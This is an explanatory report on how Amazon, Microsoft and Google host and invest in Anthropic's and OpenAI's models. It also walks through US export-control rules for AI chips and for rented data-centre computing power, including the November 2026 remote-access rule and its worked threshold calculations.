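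A customer who sees "Hosted on Azure" therefore knows where the model runs, but not who operates it. That matters to companies with strict purchasing rules. InfoQ quotes Gregor Beuster, a technical specialist, who expected Anthropic's role to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" because companies approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily. InfoQ also notes that Anthropic, as an American company, is subject to the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data that American providers hold abroad. Microsoft is subject to it too, so the law doesn't favour OpenAI's models on Azure, but a buyer of Claude has one more company to vet.

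Some outside labs have a different role in Foundry from Anthropic's. Microsoft says it manages the hosting and acts as data processor itself when customers use models through what it calls serverless API deployments.

Google offers Claude in both forms. In the older one, customers send requests to Google's addresses, and Google Cloud provides Claude as a managed service, as it does with models from Mistral, AI21 and xAI. The version that Anthropic runs itself became generally available on 22 October 2026. Customers subscribe through Google's marketplace and sign in with their Google credentials, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

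Google generally promises not to share prompts or replies with third parties, even for partner models. But customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic, because Anthropic requires it, according to Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page. On Bedrock, Anthropic accepts review by Amazon alone for Fable 5. So a company that moves from Bedrock to Google's managed version of the same model also changes who may see its conversations.

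Google also monitors the use of some competing models more closely than that of its own. It logs every prompt and reply for a group of outside models it calls "Advanced AI", which includes all versions of Claude Fable and four families of GPT models. Google employees may assess the prompts that its systems flag, so Google has access to some of what its cloud customers ask Claude and GPT. Google has a similar category for its own models, which currently contains only a version of Gemini 4 for cybersecurity work. Customers of that model who have a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default. Google says it uses the logs only to look for abuse and never to train models. The difference in monitoring may come from the labs rather than from Google, given what Anthropic demands for Fable.

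### How Microsoft lost its exclusive hold on OpenAI

Labs put up with these complications because cloud companies bring them customers. Many large businesses commit to spending a set amount with a cloud company over several years in return for discounts. All three clouds count purchases of outside labs' models towards these commitments, so a business that has already committed $50 million to AWS can buy Claude without asking for a new budget. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

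OpenAI couldn't compete for most of that business because companies that wanted its models on their cloud bill had to use Microsoft's Azure. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive partnership from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019.

Microsoft and OpenAI relaxed their terms in October 2025, allowing OpenAI to develop some products with other companies. If such a product was an API (an interface through which other software calls a model), only Microsoft's Azure cloud could offer it. Other products could run on any cloud. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with partners other than OpenAI.

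Amazon and OpenAI announced their own partnership on 27 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) set out the main terms:

- Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI: $15 billion at first, and $35 billion in the following months if certain conditions were met.
- OpenAI would expand an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, and use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.
- AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents.
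- The two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Bedrock, in which agents can remember earlier work and continue long tasks.
- They would also develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's own products, alongside Amazon's Nova models.

Amazon has made similar bargains with two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon pays the full $35 billion that depends on conditions OpenAI didn't name, its investment in OpenAI will equal about 36% of what OpenAI has agreed to spend at AWS. For Anthropic, the figure is about 30% if Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends $110 billion, which EconoTimes gives as its minimum commitment through April 2036.

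The October terms may explain why the February deal centred on Frontier and the runtime environment instead of ordinary access to GPT models. Frontier could count as something other than an API. The runtime environment is harder to classify, because developers would access it through Bedrock much as they access a model.

A contract that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 27 April made the distinction unnecessary. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can serve all its products through any cloud. Azure still gets new products first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what the products need to run. The second condition seems redundant, but it probably means that Microsoft can keep its priority by agreeing to build whatever is missing.

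Under the contract, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, so it keeps more of each sale on Azure. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, and that OpenAI's technical progress no longer affects those payments. If that percentage applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft will earn something even when OpenAI sells through Amazon.

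OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock the next day. GPT-5.4 was available in preview immediately, and GPT-5.5 was to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. AWS also added Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the runtime environment, now called Bedrock Managed Agents, which combines OpenAI's software for long tasks with Amazon's tools for memory and web access. All of it was in limited preview, but SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) notes that use of the models and Codex already counted towards AWS spending commitments.

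Six months later, on 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud. The first three models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that only invited customers could try them, for development and internal testing but not in finished products. OpenAI planned general availability "in the coming weeks". Google says the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but Digital Matters points out that neither company has said who operates them from day to day. Customers therefore couldn't tell whether the service was closer to Bedrock or to Claude Platform on AWS.

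Amazon's right to Frontier is the main remaining exclusive right, and it is somewhat hard to reconcile with Azure's right to receive OpenAI's products first. The companies may distinguish between running a product on Azure and letting another cloud company sell it. The phrase "third-party" also seems to allow OpenAI to sell Frontier directly. OpenAI's October announcement with Google covered models and Codex, which is consistent with Amazon keeping its exclusive right to Frontier but doesn't prove it.

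### Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never depended on a single cloud. Google's catalogue lists Claude models as far back as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reached an agreement with Microsoft, the last of the three clouds, on 18 November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money arrived in a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

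The two investments together could cover half of Anthropic's spending on Azure, but Microsoft's alone could cover only a sixth. Nvidia had its own reason to invest, because cloud companies buy its chips to serve customers such as Anthropic. The agreement gave Microsoft a second frontier lab's models to sell, three weeks after the October contract had loosened its ties to OpenAI.

Microsoft had invested in Anthropic before Amazon announced an investment in OpenAI. After February 2026, both cloud companies held investments in both labs, sold the labs' models and rented them computing capacity.

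### Stakes without votes

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them little voting power. Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both would hold Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by "strategic business partners." These shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so Amazon can't, for example, vote to keep Claude off Google Cloud. They generally become ordinary voting shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

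Amazon might not want to stop Google from selling Claude, because it owns part of Anthropic and gains from those sales, although AWS would rather make them itself. In an April filing, Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion, based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic later raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Competition authorities worry more that a cloud company will favour its own models or those of a lab it partly owns.

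Contracts may give the investors more influence than their shares do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. EconoTimes also says Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares, and puts Amazon's investment at $18 billion by October, $5 billion more than in April. Rijo writes that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, but Anthropic's projection shows 14.7%, so the cap may count only some kinds of shares or apply only in certain circumstances.

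The table shows the three companies' positions in late 2026. It gives a date where the latest public figure is older or the position was likely to change.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | Nova | MAI | Gemini, which neither of the others sells |
| Outside labs hosted | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and AI21; OpenAI in private preview (October) |
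| Stakes held | Anthropic: 14.7%, as projected before its listing. OpenAI: $15 billion invested in February, with $35 billion more subject to conditions | OpenAI: an investor since 2019. Anthropic: up to $5 billion promised in November 2025 | Anthropic: 13.7%, as projected before its listing, plus an option on $10 billion of shares |
| Exclusive rights that remain | Only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier (announced in February) | None over OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's products normally ship first on Azure | None announced over outside labs' models |

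## Export controls on cloud companies as chip designers

A cloud company's chips are first subject to export controls at the foundry, a contract chip manufacturer such as TSMC. This first control depends on who designed the chip, not on the company's stakes in labs or its rights to sell their models. It comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

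### Why a factory must presume that a chip is controlled

A foundry can struggle to tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. Its contract may forbid it to study the design file, and even engineers who can read the file may have trouble working out the chip's performance. BIS used to tell foundries to be wary of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090.

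A dishonest customer could also use packaging to get around the limits. A foundry makes dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, and a packaging company may then join several dies into one chip. A customer could order dies with 45 billion transistors each and have another company package two of them into a chip with 90 billion, which the foundry would never see. BIS said it had observed persistent efforts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

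BIS therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export, reexport or transfer an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph, and is for data centres. Advanced chips, which include many phone processors, are those made with a process of the "16/14 nanometer" generation or newer, or with transistors that aren't flat.

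Far fewer chips really belong under 3A090.a. A data-centre chip does if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon) is at least 5.92. The 2025 rule gave manufacturers three ways to show that a chip is below those limits:

- An approved or authorized designer supplies a data sheet, or a similar statement, with the chip's TPP and performance density.
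- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no figure given for 2028. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion and passes, while a 350-square-millimetre die counts as 35 billion and fails in 2026. The true number may be lower, and the foundry can then make a closer estimate from the design file.

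Only the data sheet works for a chip of any size, so designers of large chips have the most to gain from being approved or authorized. But that status only lets the designer's statement about a chip be accepted. The regulation still requires a statement that the chip is not in 3A090.a, although BIS's introduction to the rule sometimes reads as if an approved designer's name were enough. Amazon can't truthfully make that statement about a chip that exceeds the limits.

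### Approved and authorized designers

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025. All three large cloud companies were among them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was.

| Company | On the January 2025 list? | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Trainium |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Yes | TPU |
| Microsoft | Yes | Maia |
| Broadcom | Yes | Works on Google's TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño |
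| OpenAI | No | Jalapeño |
| Anthropic | No | In development |

BIS can add companies to the list, so either lab may have joined since. An applicant must have designed chips or have "credible plans to do so", and can't have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A committee of several agencies considers its compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent "misuse and diversion of computing resources". That last factor suits a company that runs data centres at least as well as one that only designs chips. When it drew up the first list, the committee also considered whether companies had a long history of buying advanced chips, which favoured the established cloud companies over the labs.

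A company without approval can still be an authorized designer if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a Group A:1 or A:5 country, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS describes the qualifying places largely as members of international export-control regimes. An American lab probably qualifies, but it would need to check the country lists. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself. The foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter, along with the number of 3A090.a chips it sold to the designer.

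Authorized status will become temporary after 31 December 2026. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this cut-off from 13 April, and estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers. After the cut-off, a company will count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the date of its application. Anthropic's own chip is at an early stage, so if the company applied now, its 180 days could run out before it had a chip to export.

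The rule adds definitions of five terms, but not of "designer." This hardly matters for Trainium, because Amazon owns the design and Anthropic can therefore advise on it without needing a status of its own. The list names Amazon.com, Inc. but not its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Amazon's approval presumably covers Annapurna too, since it would be of little use if it excluded the engineers who design Amazon's chips.

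Jalapeño is harder to classify. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom, which is approved, contributed to it. If Broadcom could sign the data sheet as the designer, OpenAI's status would matter much less. The foundry's quarterly report refers to the "designer" in the singular, so BIS seems to have expected one company per chip. The same problem could arise if Microsoft, which is also approved, used its rights to OpenAI's technology to extend the design. The rule doesn't specify how much of the design Microsoft would have to change before the chip became its own.

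### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

BIS changed these checks on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), designers in places where advanced chips need a licence now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

이 (2026), in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*), reports that manufacturers must now treat some designers' chips as 3A090.a unless the designer is approved or authorized. A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer exempts these chips. The change affects designers that are located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

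BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay under the transistor limit. The change also affects honest firms. In October, for example, TSMC could have packaged a Singaporean start-up's 10-billion-transistor networking chip, counted the transistors and shipped it to Singapore without a licence. Now either the start-up must first get BIS's approval or TSMC must get a licence. 이 writes that small design firms were the main users of the transistor counts, and that Korean manufacturers may suffer too, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

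The new restriction does not affect the large cloud companies, because they are approved designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change as affecting chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. An American lab with neither status could still use the transistor counts if it designed its chip in the United States. If its subsidiary in Singapore designed the chip instead, the restriction might apply, because it depends on where the designer is located as well as where its parent is.

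The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and which required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. It kept some parts, including License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that ACM lets companies send advanced chips to a private firm abroad for development, production or storage. Neither the firm, its headquarters nor its parent can be in Macau or a D:5 country, and the chips can't ultimately go to customers there. ACM doesn't cover other uses, such as training a model. Companies that use it must also keep count of the controlled items entering and leaving each facility.

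The Foundry Due Diligence Rule added the condition that a 3A090.a chip qualifies for ACM only if an approved or authorized company designed it. For a powerful AI chip, ACM eligibility is the main practical benefit of being an approved or authorized designer, because a data sheet cannot show that the chip falls outside 3A090.a.

### A Trainium chip's journey from Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes a Trainium3 chip in Taiwan and sends it to an Amazon data centre in the United States. Amazon installs it in a server and later moves the server to one of its data centres abroad. The example assumes that the chip's TPP is above 4,800, a level that a chip reaches at only 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

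| Movement | Exporter | Category | Licence question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States | None under the EAR, though TSMC ships the chip | 3A090.a | None, because a shipment into the United States is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer |
| United States to Germany | Amazon | 4A090, as a computer containing the chip | The destination doesn't require a licence |
| United States to Singapore | Amazon | 4A090 | The destination requires a licence unless Amazon qualifies for an exclusion |

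The exclusion covers chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter meets BIS's reporting requirements. Amazon should qualify in Singapore if it files the reports, though BIS warns that its instructions for them may change. ACM would not apply, because running customers' software isn't development, production or storage. In both countries, Amazon would also have to consider who will rent the server.

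Amazon's status as an approved designer does not affect any of these movements. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so Amazon must classify its server by the chip's actual performance, like any other exporter.

Amazon's status as an approved designer would matter if TSMC sent the dies to a packaging company in Malaysia before they went to the United States. TSMC would normally need a licence to reexport 3A090.a chips to Malaysia. Because Amazon is approved, TSMC could use licence exception ACM instead if the packager and the final customers met its conditions.

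If the chip's designer is instead a lab that is neither approved nor authorized, TSMC can still ship the chip directly to the United States, and the lab can send it on to its own data centre in Germany or Singapore on the same terms as Amazon. But TSMC can't use ACM to send the dies to Malaysia. TSMC would need a licence unless the exclusion for American companies applied, which could depend on whether BIS regarded the lab or the packager as the recipient.

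The lab has a different problem if its chip is less powerful. An inference chip might have a TPP of 1,500 and 60 billion transistors, many of them used for on-chip memory. The chip is outside 3A090.a, but TSMC can't rely on the lab's data sheet to show this, and the chip has too many transistors to pass the other two tests. TSMC therefore has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip when sending it to Malaysia. If the chip reached the United States first, the lab could classify it correctly and export it to Malaysia without the licence that TSMC would have needed. If Amazon had designed the same chip, TSMC could have used Amazon's data sheet to classify it correctly before it left the factory.

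### When design information is itself controlled

An engineer can also export a chip's design without shipping anything. Technology for developing or producing 3A090 chips falls under a separate code, 3E001. The EAR define development as every stage before mass production, including design concepts and layouts. But 3E001 covers only the technology "required" for such chips, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance.

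Engineers at Amazon and Anthropic exchange several kinds of information, and not all of it has the same status under this test. If Anthropic reports that its training runs spend 40% of their time waiting for memory, that information probably isn't controlled, because it describes Anthropic's own workload. If Amazon shares the circuit design that would shorten the wait, the design probably is controlled. The "high-level architectural decisions" that Amazon says the two teams discuss may or may not be controlled, depending on how specific they are. Published information, such as a public programming manual, is outside the controls.

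Where the information goes matters too. If an Annapurna engineer in California emails a controlled design file to a colleague in Israel, that is an export even though both work for Amazon. A lab can also become an exporter, as Anthropic would if Amazon lawfully gave it a controlled specification in San Francisco and an Anthropic engineer sent it to Singapore.

Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries covers technology as well as chips. The firm says the exclusion for American companies applies to transactions in general, but BIS mentions only semiconductors in its summary. A company would need to check the full text before relying on the exclusion for a design file.

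US export rules treat using a chip remotely differently from seeing how it works. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not counted it as an export when people abroad use software on an American server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. An engineer in London who tests a program on Trainium through AWS normally learns nothing controlled about the chip's circuits. If the same engineer opens a controlled circuit specification on screen, that is an export to Britain, though it may not need a licence.

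The EAR treat revealing controlled information to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or people the United States has accepted as refugees. Sharing controlled information with a Chinese engineer on a work visa at a design meeting in Seattle could therefore count as an export to China.

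Whether that meeting needs a licence depends on which control covers the information as well as on the engineer's nationality, because BIS has excluded deemed exports from some of its controls on chips and chipmaking. In a joint project, the companies have to check whether the relevant control covers deemed exports for both workforces, because Amazon's approval as a designer doesn't authorise it to share controlled technology with Anthropic's staff.

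## Export controls on cloud companies as data centre operators

Once Amazon has lawfully shipped a server to its data centre in Singapore, a company in Shanghai can rent it over the internet. Until November 2026, Amazon generally did not need an export licence for this rental, although it would have needed one to ship the server to Shanghai.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the Export Administration Regulations don't cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A cloud customer sends in data and receives the results of a calculation, but no chip, software or design.

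The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting exports of AI chips to China. A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted Nvidia chips could still rent them in Malaysia. In November 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips shipped to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. An American or Malaysian operator could still receive the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

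In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have given the government information about rentals without requiring a licence for them.

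The proposal covered only services on which customers could run software they chose. Renting a bare server from AWS would have counted, but sending questions to Claude through Bedrock probably wouldn't have. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for reports on model training. An older order still supported the identity checks, but Commerce hadn't issued a final rule by mid-2025.

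### Trusted operators under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had meanwhile started to classify the operators themselves. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a rule from October 2024, let data centres in certain countries apply for approval as trusted users. Exporters could send advanced chips to approved data centres without a separate licence for each shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), replaced that status with two new ones. Both depended on a list of favoured places, made up of the United States and 18 allies and partners. The list included Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, but not Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore or Brazil.

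| | Universal validated end user | National validated end user |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in the 19 places | Companies with neither headquarters nor ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| What approval covered | Data centres in most of the world | Data centres in one country |
| Limits | At least 75% of the company's AI computing power in the 19 places, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States | A ceiling on the company's total TPP in that country |

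Universal status was designed for the large cloud companies. One with AI chips totalling 1 billion TPP, equal to about 63,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have had to keep at least 500 million in the United States. It could have put no more than 250 million outside the 19 places, including at most 70 million, or about 4,400 H100s, in Malaysia. It would have had to build more at home or in an allied country before building a larger site in Malaysia.

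Most countries outside the 19 also had a ceiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its questions and answers on the rule that chips licensed to an ordinary company counted towards the host country's ceiling. Chips for a national validated end user counted towards that company's own allowance, and chips for a universal validated end user didn't count towards the country's ceiling either. A government that wanted more computing power therefore had a reason to prefer Amazon or Microsoft to a local firm without approval.

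BIS recognised that different companies might own a data centre's building, guard it, own the servers, secure the software and use the chips, and it told the owner of the computing equipment to apply. That works well for AWS, which usually owns and secures the equipment. It works less well for newer arrangements, such as one in which a financing company was reportedly going to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The financing company would have been the applicant, although other firms would have provided the security that BIS wanted to assess.

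The Diffusion Rule treated renting out chips as a transfer for some purposes. For certain shipments within the 19 places, the recipient had to promise not to transfer the chips elsewhere, "including through the provision of" IaaS access, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. If the chips' combined TPP exceeded 253 million (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment. The 2009 opinion still stood, but a company that had signed the promise couldn't rely on the opinion to rent the chips to a customer in Brazil, for example.

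Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Oracle, another American cloud company, argued that the rule would hand foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the large cloud companies never had to distribute their data centres according to its percentages. Ordinary commercial rentals stayed outside the controls, but BIS warned at the time that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

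### Two partial measures in 2026

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to get a licence to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to China. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the many conditions applicants must meet. Among them, the chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and an independent American laboratory must test them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the total TPP of that product the supplier has shipped to American customers.

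Some of the conditions apply only if the recipient rents out computing. The exporter must then verify that:

- the recipient continues to comply with the bans on particular users and uses, such as military ones;
- nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user who isn't named on the licence, unless BIS agrees;
- banned users won't get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

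The exporter must also list remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any of four other countries. These conditions go further than a control on hardware, because two of them concern what customers make with the chips. They would be hard to police because a customer can copy a file of weights in minutes, whereas a server is difficult to hide from an inspector who knows where it should be.

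The easier licensing policy applied only to chips going directly from the United States to China or Macau. If a Chinese company ordered H200s for Shanghai, officials would review the application case by case, but they would start from a presumption of denial if the chips were for the company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

Some exporters doubted whether the second order needed a licence. BIS had originally put the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad in a separate section. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section as the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could argue that the older one had lapsed too.

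On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said the older requirement had applied throughout, in every country outside the United States. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies in the year since BIS's announcement.

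BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR to go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of those chips "until further notice". It didn't define "bona fide". The term presumably covered an operator who had bought chips openly on a lawyer's advice and excluded a front company, but it was unclear which operators in between qualified.

The guidance applied to companies that receive chips, so it didn't affect an American operator with Chinese customers. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive 1,000 H100s but could generally rent the same number from an American cloud company nearby.

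### The customer's headquarters

BIS closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026 by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. It didn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. Instead, it made the licence for the chip depend on who will rent it. Under the new section, a company needs a licence for a transaction when all of these conditions hold:

- **Item:** the transaction involves advanced chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related ".z" items, or associated software and technology. Separate high-bandwidth memory is exempt.
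- **Movement:** someone exports or reexports the item, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- **Knowledge:** that person knows how the data centre will use the item. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't escape the requirement by avoiding obvious questions.
- **Customer:** the data centre will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.
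- **Volume:** the computing power exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

Officials will review applications case by case. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster note that companies can't use that exemption under section 744.24. A foreign manufacturer therefore can't avoid the section by building American chips into its own servers.

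BIS applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", based on where the customer has its headquarters. Johnson instead describes it as restricting exports to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the test correctly. The difference is large because BIS already required a licence to send these chips to China, while the new section affects data centres elsewhere, such as one in Frankfurt or São Paulo with a big Chinese customer.

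Whether section 744.24 applies depends on who owns or controls the customer, not on where the user is. It doesn't apply if a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai use rented chips in Frankfurt, but it does if a Chinese carmaker's subsidiary in Munich rents the same chips. A cloud company therefore can't rely on internet addresses and has to find out who owns its customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence" that covers indirect ownership and control.

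BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It says they don't pose the same threat to national security. This could matter a good deal to a cloud company with a Chinese retailer or video app as a customer. But the cloud company would have to know what the customer is running, and the same chips can both rank videos and train language models.

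Data centres in the United States seem to be outside section 744.24. The section requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and shipping a chip from an American warehouse to a building in Virginia is none of these. BIS says the rule is meant to control computing power in foreign data centres. So unless another control applied to the customer or its use of the chips, a Chinese company might be able to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, while the same rental in Frankfurt would require one. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered the Virginia rental.

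Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind the EAR, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could control remote access as well as the movement of goods. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. BIS mentioned no new statute when it announced the November rule, so the bill had probably not become law by then. If the bill becomes law, BIS could require a licence for the rental in Virginia.

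### How many chips make 12 million

Nvidia rates its H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the doubling in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A customer with 757 of these chips has access to 11,984,824 TPP, just under the threshold, and one more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, just over it.

The same calculation works for Trainium, using the speeds that Amazon publishes:

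| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 trillion | 10,392 | 1,155 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 trillion | 20,160 | 596 |

Amazon sells Trainium3 in systems of up to 144 chips. Four of these systems have a combined TPP of about 11.6 million, and a fifth takes the total over the threshold. This is very little computing power for a frontier lab. Anthropic's Project Rainier, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, has roughly 400 times as much.

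A customer just below the threshold could still train a serious model, given enough time. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that fully training its V3 model, published in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100. At that rate, 757 chips would need about 3,680 hours, or five months. By late 2026 V3 was far behind the best models, so the threshold probably allows smaller projects but makes it hard to train a frontier model on chips rented from one provider.

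TPP measures computing capacity but not how long a customer uses it. A customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds 12 million TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets far more computation.

It is also unclear whether an operator should add up the computing power it rents to different Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. The operator needs a licence only if BIS counts the combined total. A cautious operator will use that total until BIS settles the point.

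Operators must count a customer's chips across linked data centres together when applying the threshold. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Frankfurt would exceed the threshold only if the two sites were linked.

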